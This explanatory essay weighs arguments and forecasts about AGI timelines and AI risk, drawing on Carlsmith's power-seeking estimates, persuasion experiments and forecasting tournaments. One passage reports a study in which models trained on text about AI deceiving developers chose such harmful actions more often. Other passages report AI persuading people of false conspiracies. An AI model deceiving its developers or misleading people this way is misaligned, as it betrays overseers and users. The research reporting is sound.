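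She can also separately estimate the chances that her theory, model and calculation are adequate. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers need a theory of gravity, a model that includes the right planets, and correct arithmetic. Ruth's theory is that AI improves as developers put more resources into it. Her model is that the four drivers are the ones that matter and that nothing else, such as a shortage of electricity, will get in the way. Her calculation turns a rate of progress into a date. If she gives the theory a probability of 0.9, the model 0.8 given that the theory is right, and the calculation 0.97, the chance that all three are adequate is about 0.7.

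The lack of a published refutation would give Ruth more reason to trust the argument if many people had tried to write one. Sempere thinks a small, intelligent community has spent years building arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put as much work into finding the flaws. People who think the idea is nonsense when they first hear it usually move on. If that is also true of arguments for early AGI, Ruth has probably read the best case for her conclusion but not the best case against it.

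A separate argument for the same conclusion can help a great deal. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating near Geneva, Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes it created would evaporate at once. They added that if black holes didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced equally dangerous ones already. If that was wrong too, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed certain dense stars long ago. Each argument covers the possibility that the previous one fails. If Ruth had two independent arguments, each with a 30 percent chance of failure, the chance that both failed would be 9 percent. Her four drivers don't reduce the risk of failure in this way if the argument needs all of them to keep working.

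### Shlegeris writes out every step

In his 2020 talk *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris distinguished heuristic arguments from end-to-end ones. A *heuristic argument* makes a conclusion plausible but leaves steps out. For example, at 15 he read that very powerful AI would transform the world, that nobody knew how to give it the right goals, and that most other goals would lead it to kill everyone. It seemed to follow that some people should work on the problem. He later compared this argument to reasoning that nobody would use to build a car.

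An *end-to-end argument* lists everything that has to be true for the conclusion to hold. Shlegeris recommended writing down every step, with a question mark next to any he had no good reason for. Doing this exposed gaps in the argument he had read as a teenager. For example, working on AI safety now would have little point if AI were 500 years away and scientists were going to run copies of human brains on computers within 20 years.

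The step he was surest of was that AGI would change the world if it arrived, but he realised that even this depended on how much it cost to run. At $10 an hour, AGI would change almost everything, but at $500,000 an hour it would make little difference, since hardly anyone's work is worth that much.

Shlegeris listed five steps in the case for his own work and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

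| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| AGI would transform a world like the present one | 0.95 |
| It could come within about 50 years, before anything else as disruptive | 0.6 |
| People can do useful safety work in advance | 0.7 |
| Developers would use a good solution | 0.7 |
| His own research is the useful kind | 0.5 |

The product is about 0.14, which Shlegeris said was somewhat lower than his actual enthusiasm for the work. Either his enthusiasm was too high or some of the estimates were too low, and the calculation couldn't show which. Raising the last four figures by 0.1 each would nearly double the product, to 0.26, and lowering them by 0.1 each would roughly halve it, to 0.07. He also admitted that the third figure wasn't really a probability, because early research might be worth a fraction of later research instead of being either useful or useless.

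### How a choice of unit changes the date

To estimate when AGI might arrive, Shlegeris used *Laplace's rule of succession*, which gives the chance of an event that has not yet happened in a series of attempts. He imagined God drawing a ball from an urn every year, with a white ball meaning that AGI arrives. Nobody knows what share of the balls are white, so at the start every share counts as equally likely. After n years without a white ball, the rule gives:

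chance of AGI next year = 1 / (n + 2)

chance of no AGI in the next m years = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Shlegeris counted 60 years of attempts, so the chance of AGI in the following year was 1 in 62. The chance of no AGI in the next 50 years was 61/111, or 55 percent, which leaves 45 percent for AGI, though he gave about 40 percent. The second formula equals one half when m = n + 1, so the median wait was 61 years. Under this rule, the median wait is always about as long as the time already passed.

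Shlegeris then counted years of work by researchers instead of calendar years. This puts the median at the point when researchers will have doubled the total work done so far. Suppose they had put in 100,000 years of work since 1960 and 10,000 people were now in the field. They would match the earlier total in 10 years, or sooner if the field kept growing. Shlegeris estimated that the median was 10 years away or less.

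An audience member objected that a year was an arbitrary unit and that God might draw a ball every second. Shlegeris answered correctly that this makes no difference. With months, there have been 720 failures and the median wait is 721 months, which is still about 60 years. But assuming that the chance of success depends on work being done rather than time passing moves the median by about 50 years, and the arithmetic can't settle which assumption is right.

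Counting work seems better than counting calendar years, since nobody expects AGI to appear while no one is trying to build it. But a researcher in 2020 had far more computing power than one in 1970, so a year of research may not be equivalent in the two periods. Counting calendar years also gives 66 failures by 2026, which moves the median from 2081 to 2093 even though AI improved enormously between 2020 and 2026. This odd result occurs because the rule counts each year without AGI as a failure, however close researchers have come.

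Shlegeris didn't claim much for the method. When someone asked how the argument would differ for anything else, he brought up the chance of summoning a demon next year, which he said people had been attempting for about 5,000 years, and conceded the point. He defended the method as a check on people who make wild guesses, such as a 50 percent chance of nuclear war within three years. The rule is useful for that, but someone who saw only one of the two medians might think it had been calculated, when it depended largely on an unexplained choice.

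### Does multiplying steps make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky thinks that estimates like Shlegeris's 14 percent tend to be too low, and calls the error the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's reasons in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. When people estimate the probability of a later step, they often fail to fully assume that all the earlier steps have happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

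Yudkowsky's best-known example is an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. Trump survived them all. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his original opinion of Trump. But if Trump won the early contests, that opinion was probably wrong, and his chances in the later ones were much better than they had seemed.

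In the debate about AI, critics have mainly focused on Carlsmith's report, which estimates the probability that AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070, destroying most of humanity's potential. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and gave his own quick figures for the steps in the argument, each assuming that the earlier steps are true.

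| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 95% |
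| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Soares pointed out that someone who gives every step a probability of about one half will get 1.6 percent with six steps and 12.5 percent with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between these, and Soares worried that the method had largely produced it. He had also noticed the effect in his own estimate, which was 77 percent when he used a three-step version of the argument.

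Carlsmith anticipated some of this, warning in his report that adding premises may lower the result and that people find it hard to imagine earlier premises being true. He also tried a three-step version and again got about 5 percent, but he had deliberately made the two versions consistent, so their agreement proves little. When he tried low and high figures for each premise, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

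The number of steps can't explain most of the disagreement. Changing it moved Soares's own answer by 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith were 64 points apart on the same six steps. If Carlsmith accepted just two of Soares's figures, for the difficulty of building safe systems and for permanent disempowerment, his estimate would rise from 5 to 27 percent. Carlsmith gave reasons for the middling figures that Soares might attribute to caution. For instance, Carlsmith thought that smaller disasters might prompt governments and companies to act in time.

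Carlsmith also replied that some claims do require many things to happen. His example was someone being struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after winning the lottery. Anyone who refused to multiply those probabilities would badly overestimate the risk. Kaufman defends the method by describing how companies predict sales. They estimate how many people who see an advertisement will visit the site, how many visitors will start an order and how many of those will pay. He says that multiplying these rates works much better than guessing the final number of sales. However, companies can measure each rate, which nobody can do for Carlsmith's premises.

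*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, which is making an event look too likely by listing many ways it could happen. Suppose a disaster has five independent routes, each with a true probability of 5 percent. The chance of at least one is 23 percent. If a cautious person gives each route 20 percent because 5 seems too confident, the total rises to 67 percent.

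Sempere accepts that multiplication may be biased but thinks people around him were too quick to dismiss low estimates for that reason. A low result could also mean that the event depends on several uncertain conditions. He suggests splitting your credence between the two explanations, which is the same as using the argument-failure formula. If Ruth gave Carlsmith's breakdown a 50 percent chance of being right, and would otherwise believe Soares's 77 percent, her estimate would be 41 percent. With a fallback of 20 percent, it would be 12.5 percent. Sempere's own estimate of the risk was around 10 percent.

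This response seems right, because the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so any error must be in the steps or the numbers. People sceptical of AI risk often distrust theories with many steps, but guessing the final probability directly still relies on those steps without stating them.

Soares proposed breaking down the opposite conclusion as well, which is a useful check. He imagined someone who thought humanity would survive only if it had at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem was fairly easy and researchers took safety seriously. Multiplying probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. But someone who found both breakdowns convincing would put catastrophe at 5 percent and survival at 22.5 percent. Those should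 add up to nearly 100 percent, so at least one of the breakdowns must be wrong.

### An argument in words that researchers tested

In 2025 Alex Turner, who works on AI safety, argued that writing about dangerous AI might help to create it. Language models learn from text, some of which describes AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown. A model that has learned to associate AI with this behavior may behave the same way when told it is an AI assistant. Each step is plausible, but the argument doesn't show how large the effect would be, or whether later training would remove it.

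*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the idea on four fairly small language models that differed only in the text about AI they had learned from. One learned from ordinary internet text, and another from internet text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 percent artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between a safe action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. The artificial documents covered situations like those in only some of the questions.

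| Text the model learned from | Harmful choices, situations in the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The results support the general idea that models pick up behaviour from the text about AI they are trained on. Support for the specific claim about harmful text is weaker. Adding harmful text had a small effect in the situations the text described and none in the others. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion, so the effect may not have come from removing the harmful text.

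All four models then went through the kind of further training developers use to make assistants helpful and safe. Afterwards, the model trained on extra harmful text made *fewer* harmful choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away. They also found that some other ways of adding the text caused a lasting increase in harmful choices. Multiple-choice answers from small models may not predict what large ones do in use, so the question remains open. Still, a careful reader of the original argument could hardly have guessed that good examples would matter so much more than bad ones.

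Ruth can test her argument before 2030. It implies that all four drivers will still be working in 2027, so she could write down now the length of task AI systems should be able to complete by the end of that year. Suppose she thinks they have a 90 percent chance of reaching that mark if her argument is sound and a 40 percent chance if it isn't. She also keeps her fallback of a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2030 if the argument is unsound. If the systems reach the mark, the chance that her argument is sound rises from 70 to 84 percent, and her credence in AGI by 2030 rises from about 75 to 85 percent. If they miss it, the chance that the argument is sound drops to 28 percent, and her credence falls to 48 percent.

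## Should a sound argument persuade sceptics despite confirmation bias?

If Ruth's argument for AGI by 2030 is sound, she might expect it to have convinced more people by now. The economist who predicts 2050 has probably heard some version of it and hasn't changed his mind. Ruth would rather blame his bias than a flaw in her argument, but someone with a bad argument could make the same excuse.

Confirmation bias makes people slow to accept any argument against their own opinions, so even a sound argument can't be expected to convince everyone. But if sceptics give a sound argument and an unsound one the same attention, the sound one should still persuade more of them. An argument's failure to persuade them is then evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on what the sceptics did with the argument.

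### What a failure to persuade is worth

Suppose Ruth is 70 percent confident that her argument is sound. She learns that a group of sceptical economists heard it and that none of them changed their minds. People are stubborn, so she thinks this would happen with a probability of 0.6 even if the argument were sound. If it were unsound, the probability would be 0.95. Bayes' rule gives her new confidence:

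(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.42 / 0.705 ≈ 0.60

Now suppose the economists spent weeks on the argument, checked its sources and questioned its supporters. A sound argument would survive that treatment and still convince nobody much less often, say with a probability of 0.2. For an unsound one the figure might be 0.9:

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.14 / 0.41 ≈ 0.34

The same refusal lowers her confidence that the argument is sound by 10 percentage points after a casual hearing and by 36 after a careful one. As before, she gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 95 percent if the argument is sound and 30 percent if it isn't, so her overall credence in it falls from about 75 percent to 69 percent after the casual hearing, or to 52 percent after the careful one.

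Usually Ruth won't know how closely the sceptics looked at the argument. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that they studied it and a four in five chance that they never opened it, she would put the probability that they stay unmoved at 0.84 if the argument is sound and 0.98 if it isn't. Seeing them unmoved then lowers her confidence in the argument only from 70 to 67 percent. If she knew that none of them had read it, her confidence would stay at 70 percent.

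If the economists did change their minds, Ruth's confidence should rise to about 95 percent on either set of figures, because a sound argument was eight times as likely as an unsound one to persuade them. If their agreement would raise her confidence, their refusal has to lower it, so she can't count a change of mind as proof and then put every refusal down to bias.

She made up these probabilities. Psychologists have measured how people respond to arguments they disagree with, and she can use their results to estimate the figures roughly.

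### Do people resist all evidence against their opinions?

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, ran the best-known experiment on this question. They had 48 students, half in favour of capital punishment and half against, read two invented studies, one concluding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, report the results. On a scale from −8 to 8 for how convincing each study was, supporters of capital punishment gave the study that found deterrence 1.4 and the other −1.8. Opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. After reading both studies along with criticisms and replies, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against.

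Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on an argument that conflicts with their beliefs, try harder to refute it, and end up judging it weaker than one they agree with. If the economist read Ruth's argument that way, he could easily have thought it poor even if it was sound.

Ruth's test would be much less useful if evidence usually pushed people further from its conclusion. Sceptics would then stay unmoved however good the argument was, so she would learn nothing from their refusal. But the 1979 experiment had two weaknesses. The students reported their own change of opinion, and the researchers had no comparison group that read something else.

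Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment with 118 people online and got much the same ratings and self-reports. They also randomly assigned other participants to read different combinations of studies. Comparing these groups showed that people moved *towards* the evidence. Among those with moderate opinions, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each opposing study lowered it by about as much. People with extreme opinions also moved towards what they read, although the effect of the supporting studies on them was too small to be sure of.

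They found the same with videos about the American minimum wage, which was $7.25 an hour. Arguments for raising it increased the wage Republicans favoured by about $0.80 and the wage Democrats favoured by about $1.50. Arguments against raising it lowered both figures by more than a dollar. There was hardly any sign of a *backfire effect*, in which contrary evidence strengthens a belief. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already found that mixed evidence sometimes makes people more extreme, but not often.

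So people can call a study worthless and still shift a little towards its conclusion. Ruth can assume that sceptics are slow to change their minds, but not that they never will. She can't yet conclude that sound arguments persuade better than unsound ones, because the capital punishment studies that shifted people's views were fictitious.

### Puzzles whose answer someone can demonstrate

To test whether good arguments have an advantage, researchers need questions with known answers, such as the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A, often together with 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. The correct choice is A and 7, because an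 odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break it.

In 1998 Moshman and Geil gave the task to students, and 70 to 80 percent solved it after discussing it in small groups, compared with the roughly 10 to 20 percent who normally solve it alone (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, 2014). Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber try to explain such results with their *argumentative theory of reasoning* (2011), according to which people reason mainly to convince others and to judge what others tell them. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they said that people are biased and lazy when they produce their own reasons, but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate someone else's. Mercier infers that groups reason better when their members disagree, because they then spend more time evaluating. If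 that is right, the economist will mostly find support for 2050 when he thinks about AGI by himself, and will reason better in an argument with Ruth.

Groups might also improve simply because everyone follows the most confident member. To rule this out, Trouche and colleagues gave 42 students in Paris three short problems and then showed them a printed argument from another student. One problem asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The obvious answer is 10 cents, but the right one is 5 cents. Students who had given a wrong answer switched in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one. No student switched from a right answer in the 35 cases where the argument was for a wrong one.

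The researchers then tried a harder puzzle on a larger group. A married man is looking at a woman, and she is looking at an unmarried man. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say it is impossible to know, but the answer is yes whether or not the woman is married. A single argument for the right answer persuaded 65 of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, and an argument for the wrong answer persuaded none of the 19 who had been right. People who were very confident in their wrong answer were as likely to change their minds as people who weren't. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument became invalid, it persuaded only 1 of 26 people. These people were evidently following the logic and not just reacting to how the argument sounded.

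Discussion had an even larger effect. Swiss students tried the puzzle alone and then in groups. In 11 groups, at least one member had solved it alone, and all 11 groups adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single person had to convince several others who agreed with one another.

These results give real figures for Ruth's calculation. Suppose she is 70 percent sure of her answer to the bat and ball problem and shows her reasoning to someone who got a different answer. That person would refuse to change their answer about 55 percent of the time if she were right, and nearly always if she were wrong. One refusal should lower her confidence to 56 percent, and three independent refusals should lower it to 28 percent. For a problem like this, Ruth would be unwise to keep blaming bias after the third refusal.

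Discussion seems to be essential. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread much less or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. A published forecast of 2030 is like an answer shown without an explanation. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that most people underestimated how well groups would do on the card problem by discussing it, and so did specialists in reasoning.

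### When nobody can demonstrate the answer

The best argument doesn't always persuade people, even when a problem has a known answer. Trouche and colleagues also tested 151 French ten-year-olds. On two arithmetic problems, 14 of the 15 groups that contained a child with the right answer adopted it. On a problem about a stamp collector's profit from buying and selling, only 8 of 13 did, and the children often followed whoever was most confident. The researchers suspect that some children who understood the problem found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

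Arguments also fail when listeners lack a concept they need. In an earlier experiment, 13-year-olds gave worse answers about the speed of rotating objects after discussing them, probably because none of them knew the difference between speed along a path and speed of rotation. Adults have similar trouble with problems about base rates, such as the screening test for a rare disease. Most people find arguments for the standard answer no more convincing than arguments against it. Trouche and colleagues point out that experts themselves argued about some of these problems for years.

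Ruth's argument is more like these harder cases than like the bat and ball, since she can't demonstrate its conclusion. On such a question, a sound argument will persuade fewer people and an unsound one will persuade more, so a sceptic's refusal to accept her argument is weaker evidence that it is unsound.

Conversations with AI systems have shown how persuasive an unsound argument can be. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short exchange with a language model reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth among people who held it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories about events still in progress. The results were encouraging for anyone who hopes that evidence can overcome bias, but the models were arguing for the truth, so these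 two studies couldn't show whether they would have been as persuasive when arguing for falsehoods.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then instructed a model to argue either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In an experiment with 1,092 people and a model whose safeguards had been removed, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. People who heard the case for the theory thought the arguments were better than did people who heard the case against it.

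On average, then, an observer could not tell which side was true from whether someone changed their mind. Large changes were a little more informative. When the model argued against the theory, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. An observer who started at even odds and learned only that someone had made a large shift could be about 70 percent confident that the model had argued for the truth. Without a large shift, the observer's confidence should fall only to about 47 percent, because large shifts were rare on both sides. Ruth would learn very little from a sceptic who heard her argument once in this way and kept his opinion.

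False arguments did worse under two conditions that she can partly reproduce. In one, Costello and colleagues told an ordinary model to use only accurate claims. Arguing for the conspiracy then raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11. Some of the 4.6-point rise came from true facts that the model had selected to mislead. In the other, a second conversation after the first experiment corrected the false claims, and belief fell to almost 6 points below where it had started. The researchers had also told people that the model had misled them, which probably made the correction more effective than an ordinary rebuttal.

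The truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to say publicly than in what they believed. In a later experiment with four newer models, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against the theory cut the share who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by less than 9 points with every model. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake. Ruth might therefore give more weight to an economist publicly revising his forecast than to his telling her privately that she had a point. However, conspiracy theories are embarrassing to endorse, and a forecast of AGI by 2030 may embarrass an economist even if it is correct.

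How persuasive an argument is also depends on the skill of the person or AI making it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including world champions in debating. The debaters chose the British political issues they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people by an average of 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI systems moved people by 4.6 points more. When the researchers made an AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

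The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. The policy questions discussed had no agreed right answer, so the experiment didn't test whether the better side wins. It did show that listeners can't be relied on to filter out false claims during a conversation.

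Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a gifted speaker presents Ruth's argument to a room of sceptics, she should ask them again the following year what they think, after they have had time to hear the other side.

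### Who is left among the sceptics?

Suppose 900 of 1,000 experts doubt that AGI will come by 2030. All 900 read Ruth's argument, and it convinces 360 of them. If she then looks only at the 540 who are still sceptical, she will find that all of them read her argument and rejected it. Because this group excludes everyone she convinced, she might conclude that the argument never persuades sceptics, even though it persuaded 40 percent of them.

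To use the test properly, she has to know what people thought before they read the argument. She could ask experts who now agree with her what changed their minds. Many will say they always expected rapid progress, so the argument didn't convert them. People's memories of their past opinions are also unreliable, so forecasts recorded at the time would be better evidence than interviews.

It is equally hard to find out who has really considered the argument. An expert may have heard a two-sentence version from a journalist, or seen the title and guessed the rest. Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee that someone has read the arguments for short timelines or for fearing AI; many of the AI experts Severin Field surveyed had never come across basic terms from the AI safety literature. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which worried and sceptical participants studied each other's arguments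 for weeks, comes much closer to the conditions under which a refusal to be persuaded would count heavily against an argument.

Rejections of an argument, like forecasts, count as separate evidence only if they are independent. If 50 economists reject Ruth's argument because they all trust the same review of it, their rejections count as one.

### Refusing an argument you can't refute

Some sceptics will read the argument, admit that they can't find anything wrong with it, and still not believe it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends this apparent stubbornness in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read books by Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theories about catastrophes. Velikovsky seemed obviously right. Then Alexander read the critics, who seemed obviously right too, and then the replies to the critics, which convinced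 him again.

Alexander stopped being swayed by Velikovsky after reading other cranks. Several were almost as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another, so most had to be wrong. He concluded that on ancient history, his feeling of being convinced was practically worthless as evidence, and that he should believe the historians without weighing the arguments himself.

If 20 books defend mutually incompatible theories, at least 19 are false, even if a reader can't refute any of them. Before considering other evidence, the reader should give the next such book at most about a 5 percent chance of being right. Someone who doesn't know the field normally can't answer such a book after an evening's reading, because its author has had years to prepare.

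A sceptic who follows this policy is reasonable, but Ruth learns almost nothing about her argument from his refusal. He might have a 95 percent chance of staying unmoved if the argument were sound and a 98 percent chance if it weren't, in which case his refusal would lower her confidence in it from 70 percent to 69. She needs to find out whether a sceptic rejected the argument because of something in it or because he ignores all arguments of that sort.

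Alexander applies the policy mainly to subjects he knows little about, where clever but misleading arguments are common, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. An engineer who trains language models can't use it to avoid a claim about how language models improve. She should be able to say what is wrong with the claim or admit that it has some force. If she finds no error but still rejects it, Ruth can fairly ask what else she knows that counts against it.

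Ruth might apply the policy to herself too. An equally skilful argument for 2050 might have convinced her as easily as the one for 2030 did. Before she counts the sceptics' silence in her favour, she should read the best case for a later date and see whether she can refute it.

### Gödel and Wegener

Some good ideas win over sceptics quickly. In 1930 the logician Kurt Gödel announced that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements about numbers. Many mathematicians had hoped for the opposite. John von Neumann had worked towards it himself, but he understood Gödel's result almost at once and derived a further consequence within weeks. A few people objected, but logicians could check the proof line by line, and most of them accepted it within a few years.

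In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. He pointed to coastlines that seemed to fit together, and to similar fossils and rocks on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. They changed their minds in the 1960s, when magnetic surveys of the ocean floor showed that new crust was forming along underwater ridges and spreading outwards.

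A careful person who applied the persuasion test to Wegener in 1930 would have lost confidence in continental drift, even though the continents had moved. But the geologists had good reasons for some of their doubts. Physicists had calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move continents, so he couldn't explain how the movement happened. Someone who considered this objection, instead of just counting the sceptics, would have learned what evidence to look for.

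People remember Wegener because he turned out to be right, and have forgotten most of those who were resisted for decades and turned out to be wrong, so he is not a typical rejected theorist. But his case does show that competent people can study a true idea closely and still not accept it. Ruth has already allowed for this by giving a sound argument a 20 percent chance of convincing nobody who studied it. If she thinks Wegener's experience was common, she should raise that figure, and her confidence would then fall by less.

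### What machine learning researchers said in 2017

Wegener's critics were useful because they stated their objections. Grace (2017), who worked on forecasting AI and was worried about its risks, made one of the earlier attempts to collect such objections in AI, through a survey. She and her colleagues asked machine learning researchers how far people's concerns about future AI came from misunderstanding the research. Most of the 118 who answered thought misunderstandings were largely responsible, and 74 explained which misunderstandings they meant.

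As Grace understood them, several of the researchers' most common explanations amounted to the complaint that people see a few impressive demonstrations and don't realise that these are much of what AI can do, or that a system often fails when its task changes slightly. In their view, nobody knew how to build a general intelligence, so it had to be extremely far off. Grace thought it would be shocking if she knew better than these researchers how capable AI was or how easily they could extend it. She tentatively concluded that general AI was further away than she had supposed.

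She didn't defer to the researchers on everything. Some respondents dismissed worries about unemployment or about AI gaining power over people, but those are partly questions for social scientists, who hadn't settled them. She also suspected the researchers had misread the disagreement. Many seemed to assume that nobody should worry about a danger decades before it arrives, so they concluded that anyone who was worried expected dangerous AI soon. If so, they were rejecting a forecast that many worried people had never made. The survey question was also so broad that it covered both academic arguments and newspaper stories about killer robots.

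Grace could not tell how many of the 74 had read the arguments she found convincing, so their verdict alone should have changed her view only slightly. Their reasons deserved more weight because they included claims about AI that other people could check. The complaint about narrow systems was fair in 2017 but is much weaker now, because a single language model can handle a very wide range of tasks described in ordinary words. Anyone who expected AGI to be far off mainly for that reason should have moved their forecast earlier, and Grace may have revised hers in the wrong direction.

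Ruth can ask the economist for the same kind of reason. If he says only that people have always exaggerated what machines will do, he is giving a reason he would probably give whether or not her argument was sound. If he says that rewarding models for successful results works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but won't work for an accountant's judgement calls, he has identified a specific step in her argument that he disputes. She can then look for evidence about that step, and both can say in advance what result would change their minds.

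## What happened when informed people argued about AI risk for weeks?

If the economist names the step he disputes, Ruth can investigate it, but one conversation may be too short to change either of their minds. In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran two projects in which people with opposing views argued for weeks or months. They argued mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, not when AGI would arrive, so the projects didn't test Ruth's argument. But informed sceptics did hear a largely non-technical case for AI risk at length.

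### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, on other specific dangers, or on extinction in general. They made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally after reading another team's work. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive explanations.

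The AI experts and superforecasters still ended far apart on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.13 percent. The groups often agreed about nearer events, and neither persuaded the other much.

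Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers also asked people to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the fifth who did this best with the fifth who did it worst. Among superforecasters, the best put extinction from any cause at 0.4 percent and the worst at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent. People who understood their opponents' arguments may have worried less. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high estimate might predict other people's forecasts badly even if she understood their arguments.

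Some readers blamed the format for the lack of agreement. AI was one topic among many, discussion tailed off in some teams, and one participant hadn't noticed anyone with much expertise in machine learning. The Institute designed its next project partly to test whether such problems explained the disagreement.

### Eight weeks of argument

The new project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It had 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation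 that funded the project, recommended or approved the experts in this group.

The participants worked through April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on why AI might make this century unusually important, and most of them attended three sessions where they could question specialists. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

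The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an extreme collapse. To count as a collapse, world output had to stay below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A future in which AI ruled a large, productive human population would not count.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
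|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Under the equal weight view, two peers who started at 0.10 percent and 25 percent should have converged on an estimate between the two. That estimate would be about 12.5 percent with linear pooling and about 1.8 percent with log-odds pooling. Neither group's median came close to either figure.

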